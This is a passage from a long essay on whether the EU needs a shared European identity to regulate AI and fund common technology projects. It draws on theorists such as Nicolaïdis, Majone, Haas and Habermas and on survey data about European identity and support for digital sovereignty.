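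The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis named the pluralist view in 2003, when she proposed that the EU was becoming a "demoicracy", from *demoi*, Greek for "peoples". She later defined this as "a Union of peoples who govern together but not as one". She was answering Jürgen Habermas and the German foreign minister Joschka Fischer, who both wanted Europeans to forge a common identity. She proposed mutual recognition instead, meaning that each country accepts the others' ways of doing things without adopting them. The AI Act contains a modest version of this. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an approved testing body, and a certificate from a body in Portugal is valid in Finland. Finns have to trust Portuguese inspectors for this to work, but that requires much less than a shared identity.

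The Council's voting rule also fits the idea quite well, because one of its two conditions gives each people equal weight, so that Malta counts as much as Germany, while the other counts individuals.

Critics say that demoicracy is only a new name for the lack of a single European people, and that it leaves voters as powerless as before. A Polish voter who dislikes a clause in the AI Act still has no European government to vote out. Under the yellow card procedure, national parliaments can object that a proposal should be left to the member states. If a third of their votes support the objection, the Commission must reconsider the proposal, but it may then go ahead. Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig worked out principles for a demoicracy and judged that the EU came fairly close to meeting them, and that the larger failings were in national politics. They may be right, but their judgment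 would do little to satisfy the Polish voter.

*United in diversity?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, also condemns attempts to replace national feeling with a European one. It concludes that Europe should unite further, with joint armed forces and a common foreign policy, because love of one's own nation is what Europeans have in common. Hazony starts from the same attachment but would break the Union up, so the shared premise does little to settle how far Europe should integrate.

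### Whom an official identity leaves out

The anthropologist Cris Shore did fieldwork among EU officials in the 1990s. His book *Building Europe* (2000) describes how they tried to create a European people with the tools that nineteenth-century nation-builders had used, such as a flag, an anthem, a common currency and an edifying history. The official history ran from Greece and Rome through Christianity and the Enlightenment to the Union itself. Shore thought the officials were the most affected, because they came to see themselves as Europeans and drifted away from the populations they were supposed to win over. He also argued that the clearer the official picture of a European became, the more sharply it marked off people who did not fit.

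Hans Kundnani's *Eurowhiteness* (2023) is mainly about that second point. Kundnani says being European is closer to nationalism on a larger scale than to the step towards world citizenship that many EU supporters consider it, because the EU removed barriers between its members but kept or raised the ones around them. He distinguishes a civic version of this regionalism, built on things such as the welfare state, from a cultural one, and thinks the EU has drifted towards the cultural version, especially since large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015. From 2019 to 2024, a European commissioner was in charge of "Promoting our European Way of Life", with duties that included migration.

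The opinion piece in The Brussels Times inadvertently supports his view. It lists the Battle of Tours in 732 and the Ottoman sieges of Vienna, all fought against Muslim armies, among the milestones of European memory. A Muslim citizen of France or Germany would have trouble finding a place in that story except as the enemy, so an identity can exclude people even when officials offer it without imposing it.

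A fair objection to Kundnani is that every political community excludes people, and Denmark's or Japan's excludes more than Europe's does. His criticism is strongest against a cultural identity and weaker against a civic one, but the EU makes even a civic identity difficult for newcomers to acquire. Only citizens of member states are EU citizens, so an engineer from Morocco who has lived in Lyon for fifteen years may have helped pay for many European projects and still be unable to vote for the European Parliament.

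### How peasants became French

People who want to build a European identity have a good historical reply to all three versions, which is that states made the nations too. The standard example is Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). Official figures for 1863 showed that about a quarter of the French population lived in communes where people spoke no French. Weber argued that much of the countryside became French only between 1870 and 1914, through roads, railways, schools and military service. If Bretons and Provençals could learn to think of themselves as one people within two generations, the national feeling that Hazony regards as inherited is sometimes recent.

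Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983) gives the more general argument. Anderson called nations imagined because their members feel that they belong together even though they will never meet most of the others. He thought printing for profit was a major cause, since publishers looking for customers standardised the written languages, and people who read the same newspaper each morning could picture thousands of others doing so. He did not mean that nations are fake, so a European identity would be no less real for having been made up, but he was not encouraging about its prospects. "Who will willingly die for Comecon or the EEC?" he asked, naming the Soviet bloc's trade organisation and the forerunner of the EU.

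Sceptics answer that France had means of imposing a national identity that the EU lacks. Schooling became compulsory in 1882, and teachers hung a token of shame on pupils they caught speaking the local language. The army took young men away from their villages, sometimes for years. The state could keep this up for decades because Bretons, though they could vote from 1848, had no way to secede. If the EU tried anything similar, it would face a referendum on membership fairly soon.

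That answer is strong on schools and the army but weaker on the rest of Weber's account. Roads and railways gave peasants reasons, without coercion, to sell their goods in town, look for work there and learn the language of the people they dealt with. The single market does something comparable. France also shows that a state can tax and govern people who do not yet feel that they belong to it, which supports those who expect institutions to come before identity. But France could use gendarmes to enforce its rule, while the EU has to rely on consent.

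### What follows for an AI regulator and a technology fund

The AI Act already divides enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models that chatbots run on, national authorities supervise most other systems, and a board of national representatives coordinates. Pluralists can be fairly content with this, because they would want the central office to handle only what no country can handle alone, and a model on sale in 27 countries at once is plausibly such a case.

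*National Conservatism*, a statement of principles by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues that Hazony helped to draft, opposes any transfer of elected governments' authority to supranational bodies. The AI Office is a small example of such a transfer, so Hazony's allies could not accept it. Lewis would prefer to scrap the AI Act, or failing that to simplify it. Yet he lists AI evaluation and safety among the fields where Europe could make itself indispensable, and he suggests redirecting the EU's regulatory reach towards an "infrastructure of trust" for advanced AI. He seems to want a European testing body whose approval companies seek because it is worth having. Such a body could do useful work, but it could not stop companies from opting out of testing.

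Kundnani's argument gives little reason to oppose a regulator as such, but it has many implications for what the regulator should watch. Most of the AI Act's protections cover anyone in the EU, citizen or not. But when the police or border authorities use a high-risk system, its registration goes into a non-public part of the EU database. Migrants are among those most exposed to these systems and least able to complain to a member of parliament.

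The sovereigntists are open to some common spending. Chamberlain and colleagues accept agreements between states on trade and defence, and also "common projects that respect the independence of their members". A technology fund that countries join by treaty, with fixed contributions and a right to leave, seems to qualify. So they find common rules harder to accept than common spending, although money is usually seen as the difficult part. They object to being outvoted, and no country can be outvoted into a voluntary fund. Even a fund inside the EU budget fits their principles better than a law passed by majority, because the budget needs every government's agreement.

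In *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit*, a short version of his argument published in Brussels Signal, Lewis concedes that the EU can "coordinate, regulate, and subsidise", which would cover both a regulator and a fund. He even wants the successor to Horizon, the EU's research programme, to take shares in risky long-term projects instead of giving grants. That is a bolder use of common money than most of what the EU does now. Someone would have to choose the companies, which looks a lot like the picking of winners he condemns, and taxpayers in 27 countries would bear the losses when a twenty-year investment failed.

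Pluralists would want each people to consent to its share of a chip fund. The treaties already allow at least nine member states to pursue a project through the EU's institutions without the others, and the fund could begin that way. If politicians presented chips as the defence of a civilisation, critics such as Kundnani would object to that language more than to the fund. The Dutch technologist Bert Hubert (2024) distrusts such language for a more practical reason, arguing in *Don't say 'Europe Must Invest in XYZ'* that people who say "Europe must invest" usually don't specify who will pay or do the work.

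Treaties, opt-ins and plain accounting would probably be enough for a supercomputer with fixed shares of computing time. They help less with the chip plant in Saxony during a shortage. The pluralists can offer Finland a carefully drafted contract and the right to sue, but Lewis's principle that national governments decide would leave the choice to the German government, as the Finns feared.

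## The view that common institutions can come first

Some people would let the EU write technology rules, and perhaps pay for chip plants, without waiting for Europeans to see themselves as one people. Some supporters of this view think the EU doesn't need a shared identity for the work it does. Others think it will need one for its larger plans, but that living under common institutions will produce it. Politicians often conflate these arguments, but only the second depends on a forecast that could prove wrong if Finns and Portuguese stay indifferent to one another.

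People who think a shared identity is unnecessary tend to want party politics kept out of Brussels, while those who expect identity to follow from common institutions usually want more politics there, since voters are unlikely to grow attached to something they never notice.

### Rules without losers

The identity-first argument begins with the claim that common decisions create losers. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, argued for much of the 1990s that the EU's proper work creates hardly any. He saw the EU as a "regulatory state" whose job is to correct market failures. Suppose a hospital in Porto cannot tell whether a program that reads X-rays works, so it buys none, and the developers of good programs lose a sale. A common test would help the hospital, its patients and those developers. Only the sellers of bad software would lose, and few people would object. Majone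 thought regulation should aim at changes that economists call Pareto-efficient, which make some people better off and nobody worse off.

If nobody loses from a decision, nobody has to accept defeat, and it doesn't matter whether Danes regard Spaniards as their own people. Majone went further and argued that majorities should stay out of such decisions. *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Føllesdal and Hix, 2006), the fullest reply to him, summarises his reasoning that a dominant European Parliament or an elected Commission would use regulation to reward its own voters. Rules that help everyone would become rules that take from some and give to others, and the EU would lose legitimacy. Countries make their central banks independent for a similar reason. Majone thought the EU suffered from a "credibility crisis" and prescribed more openness, more expertise, review by courts and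 protection for minorities, none of which requires a shared European identity.

Majone also offered an explanation for why the EU makes so many rules and spends so little. A regulator needs only a small budget, because the companies it regulates pay most of the cost of complying. A Commission that wants influence but has little money will therefore write rules. This would hold even if Europeans shared a strong identity, so it is an alternative to the explanations based on weak identity and on voting procedure.

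The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* (2002), based his argument less on EU policies having no losers than on voters having little interest in them. Voters in western Europe cared most about health care, schools, crime, pensions and taxes, all of which national governments ran. The EU dealt with matters such as technical standards and trade. He concluded that people were sensible to ignore European elections, and that trying to involve them more would probably fail.

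Moravcsik thought the EU was supervised despite public indifference. Ministers in the Council answer to parliaments and newspapers at home, and a law must get past the Commission, a large majority of governments, the European Parliament and the courts. A government that loses in the Council may also get a second chance. Føllesdal and Hix mention the directive on company takeovers, which Germany opposed and the Parliament stopped in July 2001. Moravcsik expected only moderate laws to survive so many hurdles, and the losing side can accept moderate laws more easily.

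The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf supplied the terms that most people now use in this debate. A government earns input legitimacy through citizens' participation and output legitimacy by solving their problems. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf connected this distinction to identity. If a government's authority comes from majority votes, the minority has to believe that the majority wishes it no harm, which takes a fairly strong sense of shared identity. If its authority comes from results, people only need to share interests broad and lasting enough to justify a common institution. The same person can belong to several groups with shared interests, such as one for fishing waters and another for chips.

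Output legitimacy is vulnerable when technology projects disappoint. When a national project such as France's Minitel disappoints people, they can vote out the government without losing faith in the state. A European chip fund that rested only on its results would have little other support if the chips were late, as they often are. Scharpf himself thought the EU was good at removing national barriers to trade, because the Commission and the courts could do that under the treaties, but worse at building common protections, because governments had to agree on them first.

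### Who loses from an AI law

Føllesdal and Hix accept that experts may be the right people to make decisions that have no losers, but they deny that the EU mostly makes such decisions. They arrange its policies along a spectrum, from those with almost a single correct answer to those that mainly redistribute money. The last column of the table below extends the spectrum to technology.

| Position on the line | Føllesdal and Hix's examples | A technology counterpart |
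|---|---|---|
| Close to one correct answer | Property rulings, product safety standards | A common file format for reporting AI faults |
| Mostly efficiency, but open to dispute | Interest rates, competition policy | Stopping a large platform from favouring its own apps |
| Efficiency mixed with redistribution | Single market, environmental and workplace rules | The AI Act's duties for hiring software |
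| Mostly redistribution | Spending on farmers, poorer regions and researchers | Chip plants and supercomputers |

Most EU law belongs in the third row. Opening a market hurts firms that used to have it to themselves, and emissions limits cost factories money even when the public gains more than the factories lose.

The AI Act's rules on hiring software show how a worthwhile regulation can still leave some people worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing this software for bias saves job applicants €500 million a year in losses from unfair rejections and costs developers €300 million. The rule brings a net gain of €200 million, but it isn't Pareto-efficient because developers lose money. Paying them €300 million would make it so, but that would be common spending, which Majone wanted to keep separate from regulation. In practice, nobody compensates them.

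Some choices in AI law would remain disputed even if everyone agreed on their effects. If police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station for ten suspects, a strict setting might find six of them and flag ten innocent people, while a looser one might find nine and flag 200. An engineer can measure these results but has no special authority to decide whether finding three more suspects justifies flagging 190 more innocent people. The AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing child, and lets each country decide whether to allow even those. The legislators evidently did not treat this as a technical question or expect all Europeans to agree on it.

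The Act also affects growth and jobs. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which probably protects some work and makes the systems more expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the fear that a fixation on rules will put off the investors and skilled people a European AI industry needs. The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter to Europe's leaders from a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists, made "Simplification over Suffocation" its first priority in October 2026. The Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A delay gives developers more time but leaves job applicants unprotected by those duties for longer. People can reasonably support or oppose it, depending on whose interests they think should come first.

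Majone could reasonably reply that elected politicians can settle the trade-offs in the law and leave the testing methods to experts. The AI Act roughly follows that plan, but it also requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, and private standards bodies are writing the standards that companies will use to meet that requirement. How accurate a program that rejects job applicants should be depends partly on who should bear the consequences of its mistakes, so the experts end up making some political decisions as well as technical ones.

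Føllesdal and Hix also doubt that the EU can rely on voters staying indifferent. People learn what they care about partly from hearing parties argue over it, so an issue on which no parties compete will look boring. AI is a plausible example of an issue that voters could come to care about. Hardly anyone campaigned on it in 2002, but by November 2026 national leaders were debating its benefits and dangers at a summit in Dublin (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). Leaders' interest isn't the same as voters' interest, but a law that affects job applications and policing is more likely to interest voters than a law on labelling machine parts.

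None of this shows that AI rules need a European identity. Føllesdal and Hix conclude that the EU needs political competition, with rival leaders, rival programmes and an opposition that can say what it would have done differently. The EU has no government-in-waiting. Voters who dislike its policies find few politicians offering different European policies and many offering to leave or dismantle the EU, so ordinary discontent turns into opposition to the whole system. Føllesdal and Hix also worry that good results under unaccountable officials may not last, because nothing ensures that wise officials will have wise successors and because producers lobby regulators heavily. The danger seems greater in AI than in most industries because AI companies know so much more about their products than regulators do.

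The argument that a shared identity is unnecessary mostly doesn't cover common spending. Majone excluded redistribution from it, and in Moravcsik's account voters care about taxes. But it may cover a modest fund. If the EU put €10 billion into chip research over seven years, it would cost about €22 per resident, or a little over €3 a year. Few people would protest, while the laboratories and firms that stood to benefit would lobby hard, as farmers have long done. At that scale, the likelier problem is that money would go to well-connected applicants. Resentment between countries becomes a serious risk with larger sums, once governments start comparing what they pay in with what they get back.

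### Loyalty that follows results

The idea that a shared identity will follow common institutions goes back to the EU's beginnings. In 1952 six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied what happened next in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), and the theory he drew from it became known as neofunctionalism.

In Haas's account, governments give a common body a narrow job because each expects to gain. Affected companies, unions and parties then start to lobby the body and find allies in other countries. Soon the body can't do its job well without powers in related fields. A common market in coal, for example, doesn't work properly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal. Haas called this pressure to expand "spillover". As the body takes on more, the groups that depend on it come to expect things from it and defend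 it, and their loyalties shift towards it.

Something like this is visible in technology. Companies that must comply with the AI Act employ people to follow policymaking in Brussels, and industry groups from different countries lobby together. A regulator that has to examine the most powerful AI models needs computing power and specialists, which gives it a reason to ask for money. A common AI rule could conceivably lead in this way to a common AI laboratory, without anyone having set out to unite Europe.

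But Haas used "loyalty" in a thin sense. A population was loyal to institutions if it habitually obeyed them over a long period and turned to them to meet important expectations. He mostly studied leaders of parties, unions and business, and he considered surveys of public opinion unnecessary. An American software company with a large Brussels office could come close to being loyal in this sense. Such loyalty does not imply that people in one member state feel obliged to help people in another. Haas's process might produce all the loyalty that common rules need but very little of the mutual obligation that David Miller thought redistribution requires.

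Later events also weakened Haas's theory. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Council for about seven months, partly over plans for more majority voting. Haas admitted that he had underestimated nationalism, and in the 1970s he described his own theory as obsolescent. Hooghe and Marks argue that spillover also looks less automatic once voters are paying attention. Defenders of Haas can point out that integration resumed in the 1980s and that each crisis since has left the EU with more powers, but they would still need to show that loyalty grew too.

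### A public that forms by arguing

In his 1995 reply to Dieter Grimm, Jürgen Habermas agreed with him about most of what Europe lacked, but thought a constitution was a way to supply it. He believed that citizens of a democracy form their common identity, and keep changing it, by arguing under common rules, and that European nations had come about this way.

Suppose that a European election really decided the law on children's use of AI chatbots. Parties would need votes in many countries, so a Dutch party that wanted strict limits would have to find arguments that worked in Spain. Dutch newspapers would report what Spaniards thought, because Spanish opinion would affect the rules for Dutch children. The losing side would obey the law and try to change it at the next election. After several such elections, people would have learned that their opponents keep to the rules and sometimes have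 a point, and that majorities change. Habermas expected this experience to make them willing to carry burdens for one another as fellow citizens, even without a common ancestry or language.

Habermas's view differs from Majone's at almost every point. Majone would give the chatbot law to an expert agency to keep elections from distorting it, while Habermas thinks elections create the public. Føllesdal and Hix agree with Habermas on this and suggest that a European identity may grow out of party competition, as mass elections helped turn local identities into national ones.

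The loyalty Habermas had in mind is called constitutional patriotism. Dolf Sternberger, a German political scientist, coined the term in 1979, and Habermas made it famous in the 1980s while arguing over how Germans should remember Nazism. He thought Germans could no longer take simple pride in their national history and should instead be loyal to the democratic principles of their post-war constitution. He later applied the idea to Europe, where each people would interpret the same principles in light of its own past, so Poles, for example, would not have to adopt German memories. He cited Switzerland and the United States as evidence that a political culture can hold together people of different languages or origins.

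A common objection is that the principles are not specific to Europe. Norwegians and Canadians believe in free speech and fair elections too, so these beliefs give a Dane no special reason to pay for a plant in Saxony rather than one in Ontario. Habermas's defenders answer that people become attached to the institutions and disputes through which they worked out the principles. Europeans might, for example, take pride in their data protection law because they made it together. That answer seems adequate for common rules, because someone attached to fair European procedures has a reason to obey a law they opposed. It is less adequate for money, since a fair procedure can make the decision to fund the plant legitimate without making Finns want to vote for it.

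### The charge of circularity

Critics say this is circular, because common institutions need the trust they are supposed to create. The proposed European constitution ran into something like this problem, since it needed approval from the peoples it was meant to turn into a public. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The French campaign had at least some of what Habermas wanted, as about 69% of voters turned out after months of heated public argument. But French voters were mostly arguing with one another.

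The charge of circularity is logically weaker than it sounds. Haas's first stage needs only self-interest, and the process can then continue as long as each stage leaves people with at least as much trust as the next requires. Suppose, on an invented scale, that common product standards require no trust and create 2 units, an AI law requires 2 and raises the total to 4, and a chip fund requires 4. Europe can then get as far as the fund. If the fund raises the total only to 5 and a large common budget requires 9, the process stops at the fund.

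The dispute is therefore about how much trust each stage creates, and on this point the two arguments for putting institutions first conflict. Moravcsik thought the EU needed little public support because it worked on matters that voters ignored. If voters ignore an AI law and a national authority applies it, the law may work very well but create almost no trust in other Europeans. Common rules could then multiply for decades without bringing a common budget any closer. Public dispute over the law might create trust, as Habermas hoped, or the national resentment that Hooghe and Marks describe. A stage can also reduce trust, as the euro crisis probably did. How much institutions have changed what people feel has to be judged from the evidence on past attempts.

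### Participation in technology policy

Several current writers on technology apply the democratic half of this argument without requiring a European identity first. Youngs (2025), in *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, argues that the EU has put so much effort into technological sovereignty that it has neglected democracy. Fining Apple or funding a European cloud shifts power from American companies to the EU, governments or European companies, but it doesn't give citizens any more say. Youngs wants the EU to add "tech citizenship", meaning that citizens influence how technology develops and can challenge both companies and states.

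He doubts that European technology is democratic just because it is European. European companies may behave as American ones do, and some of the worst pressure on independent media in Europe comes from member governments. *Europe's Digital Sovereignty is a Democratic Imperative*, by the German policy analyst Schwope (2025), makes a similar point, citing the software company SAP, which dropped diversity standards in response to US politics. Schwope wants enforceable standards as well as European champions. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, treats sovereignty as a means to accountability and participation, not an end in itself.

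These writers hold that technological sovereignty belongs to citizens, who get their standing by taking part. They therefore don't have to decide who is culturally European. Their view also partly addresses Kundnani's worry about exclusion, at least if people without EU citizenship can take part.

Europeans haven't taken part much when invited, which is a difficulty for this view. Youngs acknowledges that people have made strikingly little use of the European Citizens' Initiative, an online petition system, and that the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large consultation that ended in 2022, drew no mass involvement and had no identifiable influence on policy. Experiments in which AI moderates citizens' debates also seem to have levelled off at a modest scale. He thinks this is because officials consult citizens but keep the decisions for themselves, and are uneasy about protest movements.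 He contrasts this with Taiwan, where the Sunflower protest movement gave rise to vTaiwan, a platform for public debate on policy. He may well be right, but Taiwan's protesters already belonged to one political community, with a government they could all press. Youngs says that democracy requires rebuilding an "active, cohesive political community", but he does not say that it must be a single European one. A citizens' assembly on data centres in Amsterdam could strengthen attachment to Amsterdam more than to Europe.

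Miszlivetz, Luli and Dóka (2026), in *Europe's Choice*, take a position between this view and the identity-first one. They think the EU can become a viable community only by combining shared values with common capacities, including in digital governance, so neither has to come first.

### Necessity in place of identity

Other writers base the case for common institutions on need. The European Policy Centre's *The AI revolution could make or break European integration* (2026) calls for a common European AI agenda. Its title resembles Haas's idea that practical problems drive countries together, though "or break" is more cautious than Haas was in 1958. The group behind Europe 2031, a story about a Commission official who cannot get her bosses to take AI seriously, thinks AI calls for the most ambitious political programme in post-war European history. According to Science|Business' *Europe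 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the group wants Europe to accept "ugly trade-offs" and build bargaining power instead of betting on spectacular projects.

In the chip-plant game from the identity-first argument, Finland should pay only if it thinks Spain is more likely than not to pay. Now suppose that AI makes the plant more valuable, so that each country gets 5 instead of 3 if both pay, and nothing else changes. Finland should then pay if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Spain will, so urgency can reduce the trust needed to cooperate. But a country that doesn't pay may also gain more from a more valuable plant. If letting the other pay is now worth 4 instead of 2, Finland should again pay only if it thinks Spain is more likely than not to do so. Urgency therefore helps most where the partners can keep non-payers from sharing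 the benefit, for example by reserving computing time for the countries that paid for the computer.

The record so far suggests caution about relying on urgency. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists seemingly compelling reasons for Europeans to change how they cooperate, including Russian aggression, a possible American withdrawal and declining competitiveness, but finds governments still stuck with much the same mixture of loose coordination and supranational rule. The54's signatories warned leaders that anything left out of the 2028–2034 budget would not exist before 2035, and six weeks later the leaders failed to agree on that budget.

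Urgency also doesn't settle how to divide what Europe gains. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by experts whom the economist Monika Schnitzer convened, warns that AI puts the prosperity, sovereignty and security of all Europeans at risk unless Europe acts this year. It leaves the distribution of AI's gains outside its scope, along with what a healthy democracy might look like once AI is that powerful, though it says both need urgent attention. That is a sensible way to limit a long document, but a Finnish voter whose taxes would help build a plant in Saxony is likely to ask about distribution first.

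## What surveys say about European identity and support for common technology policy

A pollster who wanted to know how far Finns would go along with common technology policy could ask them four quite different questions:

1. Do you feel European?
2. Should Europe make more of its own technology?
3. Should Finland help pay for a chip plant in Germany, even if your taxes go up?
4. If Finland votes against a European AI law and loses, should it apply the law anyway?

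Pollsters regularly ask whether people feel European and whether they support common policies. They sometimes mention a cost but rarely say who would pay it, and they hardly ever ask whether people would accept being outvoted. The identity-first argument is about whether people will accept losing votes and paying for common policies, so most polls provide only indirect evidence about it.

### Feeling European

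The European Commission's main survey of public opinion, the Eurobarometer, has run since 1973 and covers every member state. GESIS's *National Identity*, a guide from a German archive that keeps the data, lists the ways interviewers have asked about identity. In 1982 they asked whether people ever thought of themselves as citizens of Europe as well as of their own country, and whether this happened often, sometimes or never. In 1992 they began to ask the question that most research on European identity has used since. Its later form is "Do you see yourself as ...?", and a Finn would hear these answers:

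- Finnish only
- Finnish and European
- European and Finnish
- European only

Until 2013 the question began with "In the near future", so for two decades respondents were, strictly speaking, predicting. The last wave GESIS lists for it is November 2018.

Between 1992 and 2013, 51–63% of respondents saw themselves as at least partly European, and 33–46% identified only with their nationality, according to Eurobarometer's *EU Citizenship*. These shares stayed within a fairly narrow range even though the Union grew from 12 members to 28. Differences between countries were much larger. In 2013, 77% of people in Luxembourg felt European in some way, compared with 44% in Greece, 34% in Ireland and 33% in the United Kingdom.

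Since 2010, Eurobarometer interviewers have asked people how far they agree with the statement "You feel you are a citizen of the EU". In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), 75% agreed, two points more than in autumn 2025. This equals the record set in spring 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Survey shows record support for EU membership as security threats grow*. Interviewers spoke to 26,415 people between 12 March and 5 April (Eurobarometer factsheet, 2026). Agreement was highest in Luxembourg (92%), Portugal (89%), and Spain and Ireland (both 86%), and lowest in Greece (56%), Bulgaria (57%) and Czechia (62%).

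In autumn 2013 the figure was just under 60%, so it has risen by about 15 points. Brexit explains a little of this, because it removed one of the least enthusiastic countries from the average. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) estimates that this lifted European averages by around 2 points. The rest comes from a change in how people in the remaining countries answer.

### What the questions hide

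Eurobarometer's questions about EU citizenship and European identity can give very different pictures of the same country. In 2011, 71% of Irish respondents felt they were EU citizens. Two years later, only 34% saw themselves as European in any way. Irish feeling may have changed a little in between, but a likelier explanation for most of the gap is that people treat the citizenship question partly as a question of fact. Irish passports have "European Union" on the cover, and someone can agree that they are an EU citizen without feeling European.

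The "see yourself as" question has a different weakness when its answers are added up. "Italian and European" covers both a person who thinks about Europe every day and a person who ticks the box because Italy is in Europe. YouGov offers Italians a finer scale, with an option for feeling equally Italian and European. In six polls from April 2022 to January 2025, collected by What UK Thinks' *Do you see yourself as European or Italian?*, 72–79% chose an answer that included some European identity, but 51–55% felt more Italian than European or not European at all, and only 6–10% put Europe first. Hooghe and Marks would give more weight to the 72–79%, since they think identity obstructs integration mainly when it is exclusive, and only 12–17% of Italians called themselves Italian and not European. Someone who thinks a European government needs a European people would give more weight to the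 6–10%.

Nor does either question ask what people think they owe to other Europeans.

*A Community of Fate* (Kuhn, Seimel and Michaelis, 2024) calls the usual survey question "somewhat crude" and instead combines many surveys from 34 countries over 41 years to estimate how European people in each country felt in a given year. Some questions are easier to say yes to than others, so its statistical model adjusts for each question's difficulty. The resulting scores are relative to the average across all countries and years. They can show that Germans feel more European than they did in the 1990s, but not whether they feel European enough to share a budget.

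Kuhn and her colleagues find that European identity has grown over the past decade, but unevenly. German identification with Europe fell until the late 1990s and then rose more than in Belgium, France or the Netherlands. The French felt the most European of the four from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and now feel the least. Spaniards and Portuguese identify with Europe much more than they did in the mid-1990s, while Greeks and Italians are roughly where they were 40 years ago. In the Nordic countries, identity has risen for decades but is still only about average.

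Kuhn and colleagues also compare identity with support for the EU, meaning approval of its institutions and policies. In the Netherlands both declined slightly in the 1990s. After 2004 Dutch people felt steadily more European, while their support for the EU continued to fall gradually. They suggest that both trends could have the same cause, since people who notice the EU more may identify with it more and also criticise it more. Identity and support also differ in Denmark and Finland. Finns use the euro and Danes rejected it, yet Danes identify with Europe more strongly. A government that waited for its citizens to feel more European before proposing a common fund might find that they felt European but disliked the fund.

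### European technology as a general wish

Large majorities of Europeans want more European technology when survey questions don't mention cost. In the Commission's special Eurobarometer on digital policy, carried out in all member states in February and March 2026, 85% wanted the EU to give priority to investment in digital services that Europeans develop and control, and 82% wanted it to depend less on technology from outside. The Commission published the results on 17 June with its annual report on digital progress (European Commission, *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress*, 2026). *Digital Decade 2026* (Woman Digital, 2026), a summary of the same survey, adds that 79% thought digital policy should be a priority for the EU's future. Support for European-controlled infrastructure was strongest in Sweden (94%), Finland (93%) and Denmark (92%), according to *Europeans want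 less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026).

The same survey included a question close to one about common rules. Respondents chose between two statements about AI, which The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reproduces. One was that governments should regulate AI carefully for safety even if developers "face some constraints", and the other was that AI should develop with as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. Respondents preferred careful regulation by 80% to 15%. The question does mention a group that could lose out from regulation, AI developers, but few respondents belong to it. It also doesn't specify whether Brussels or a national government should write the rules.

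In a short Eurobarometer published in July 2026, 63% of respondents wanted EU rules that restrict children's access to social media by age, while 13% preferred to leave the matter to parents and schools, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Most supported such rules even though the question named the EU as the rule-maker and rules about children seemed likely to arouse national feeling.

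The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found in its eupinions survey that 67% of people across the EU would prefer European AI applications, social media and cloud services to the ones they use now, provided the European services offered comparable functions (*Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa*, 2 November 2026). Users would give up little by switching under that condition, yet a third of respondents still did not say they would prefer the European services.

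YouGov surveyed over 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland between 6 and 16 March 2026 about replacing American services such as data storage, email and payments with European ones. Scott's *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that about 60% thought this a good idea, 13% thought it a bad idea, and 25% did not know. Respondents were much less sure it could happen, with 40% calling it realistic and 41% unrealistic. Germans were the most doubtful. 51% of them called it unrealistic, though only 12% disliked the idea. Similarly, most people in a European Council on Foreign Relations study wanted a stronger and more united Europe, but around 68% saw decline instead of renewal, according to Euronews' *Europeans still believe in the European dream* (2026).

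This kind of support is wide but probably rather shallow. In Spain, 86% of people think Europe should develop its own technologies, but only 29% have heard of digital sovereignty, according to Fundación Telefónica. In January 2026, the French government announced and heavily promoted a plan to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French system for its own video calls. Two months later, 89% of French respondents told YouGov they had heard little or nothing about it. People can hold sincere opinions on subjects they have barely thought about, but a campaign or a bill could quickly change those opinions.

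### When the question names a price

A few pollsters do mention a cost. Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026), an online poll for Politico, surveyed 6,698 people in France, Italy, Spain, Germany, Poland and Belgium between 13 and 21 March 2026. The market research company NielsenIQ surveyed Poles for the Digital Poland Foundation's *Seven out of ten Poles are willing to pay extra* (2026). The European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey* reports a question about the EU's resources. The table lists these results and those from the Commission's digital survey in descending order.

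| What people agreed to | Who would pay | Agreed | Source and area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more self-reliant Europe, "even if that comes at a higher economic cost" | Nobody in particular | 87% | Cluster17, six countries |
| Greater means for the EU to face global challenges | Nobody in particular | 73% | European Parliament, EU |
| Paying more for Polish or European technology | The buyer | 71% | Digital Poland Foundation, Poland |
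| More public money for public transport at home, even with higher taxes | The country's own taxpayers | 65% | Cluster17, six countries |
| Switching to an EU-based digital provider at a slightly higher cost | The buyer | 58% | The Brussels Times, EU |
| Ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 | Car makers and car buyers | 42% | Cluster17, six countries |

The subjects are too different for a strict comparison, but support tends to fall when the cost is more clearly the respondent's own. It is easier to imagine someone else paying "a higher economic cost" than a tax or a monthly bill.

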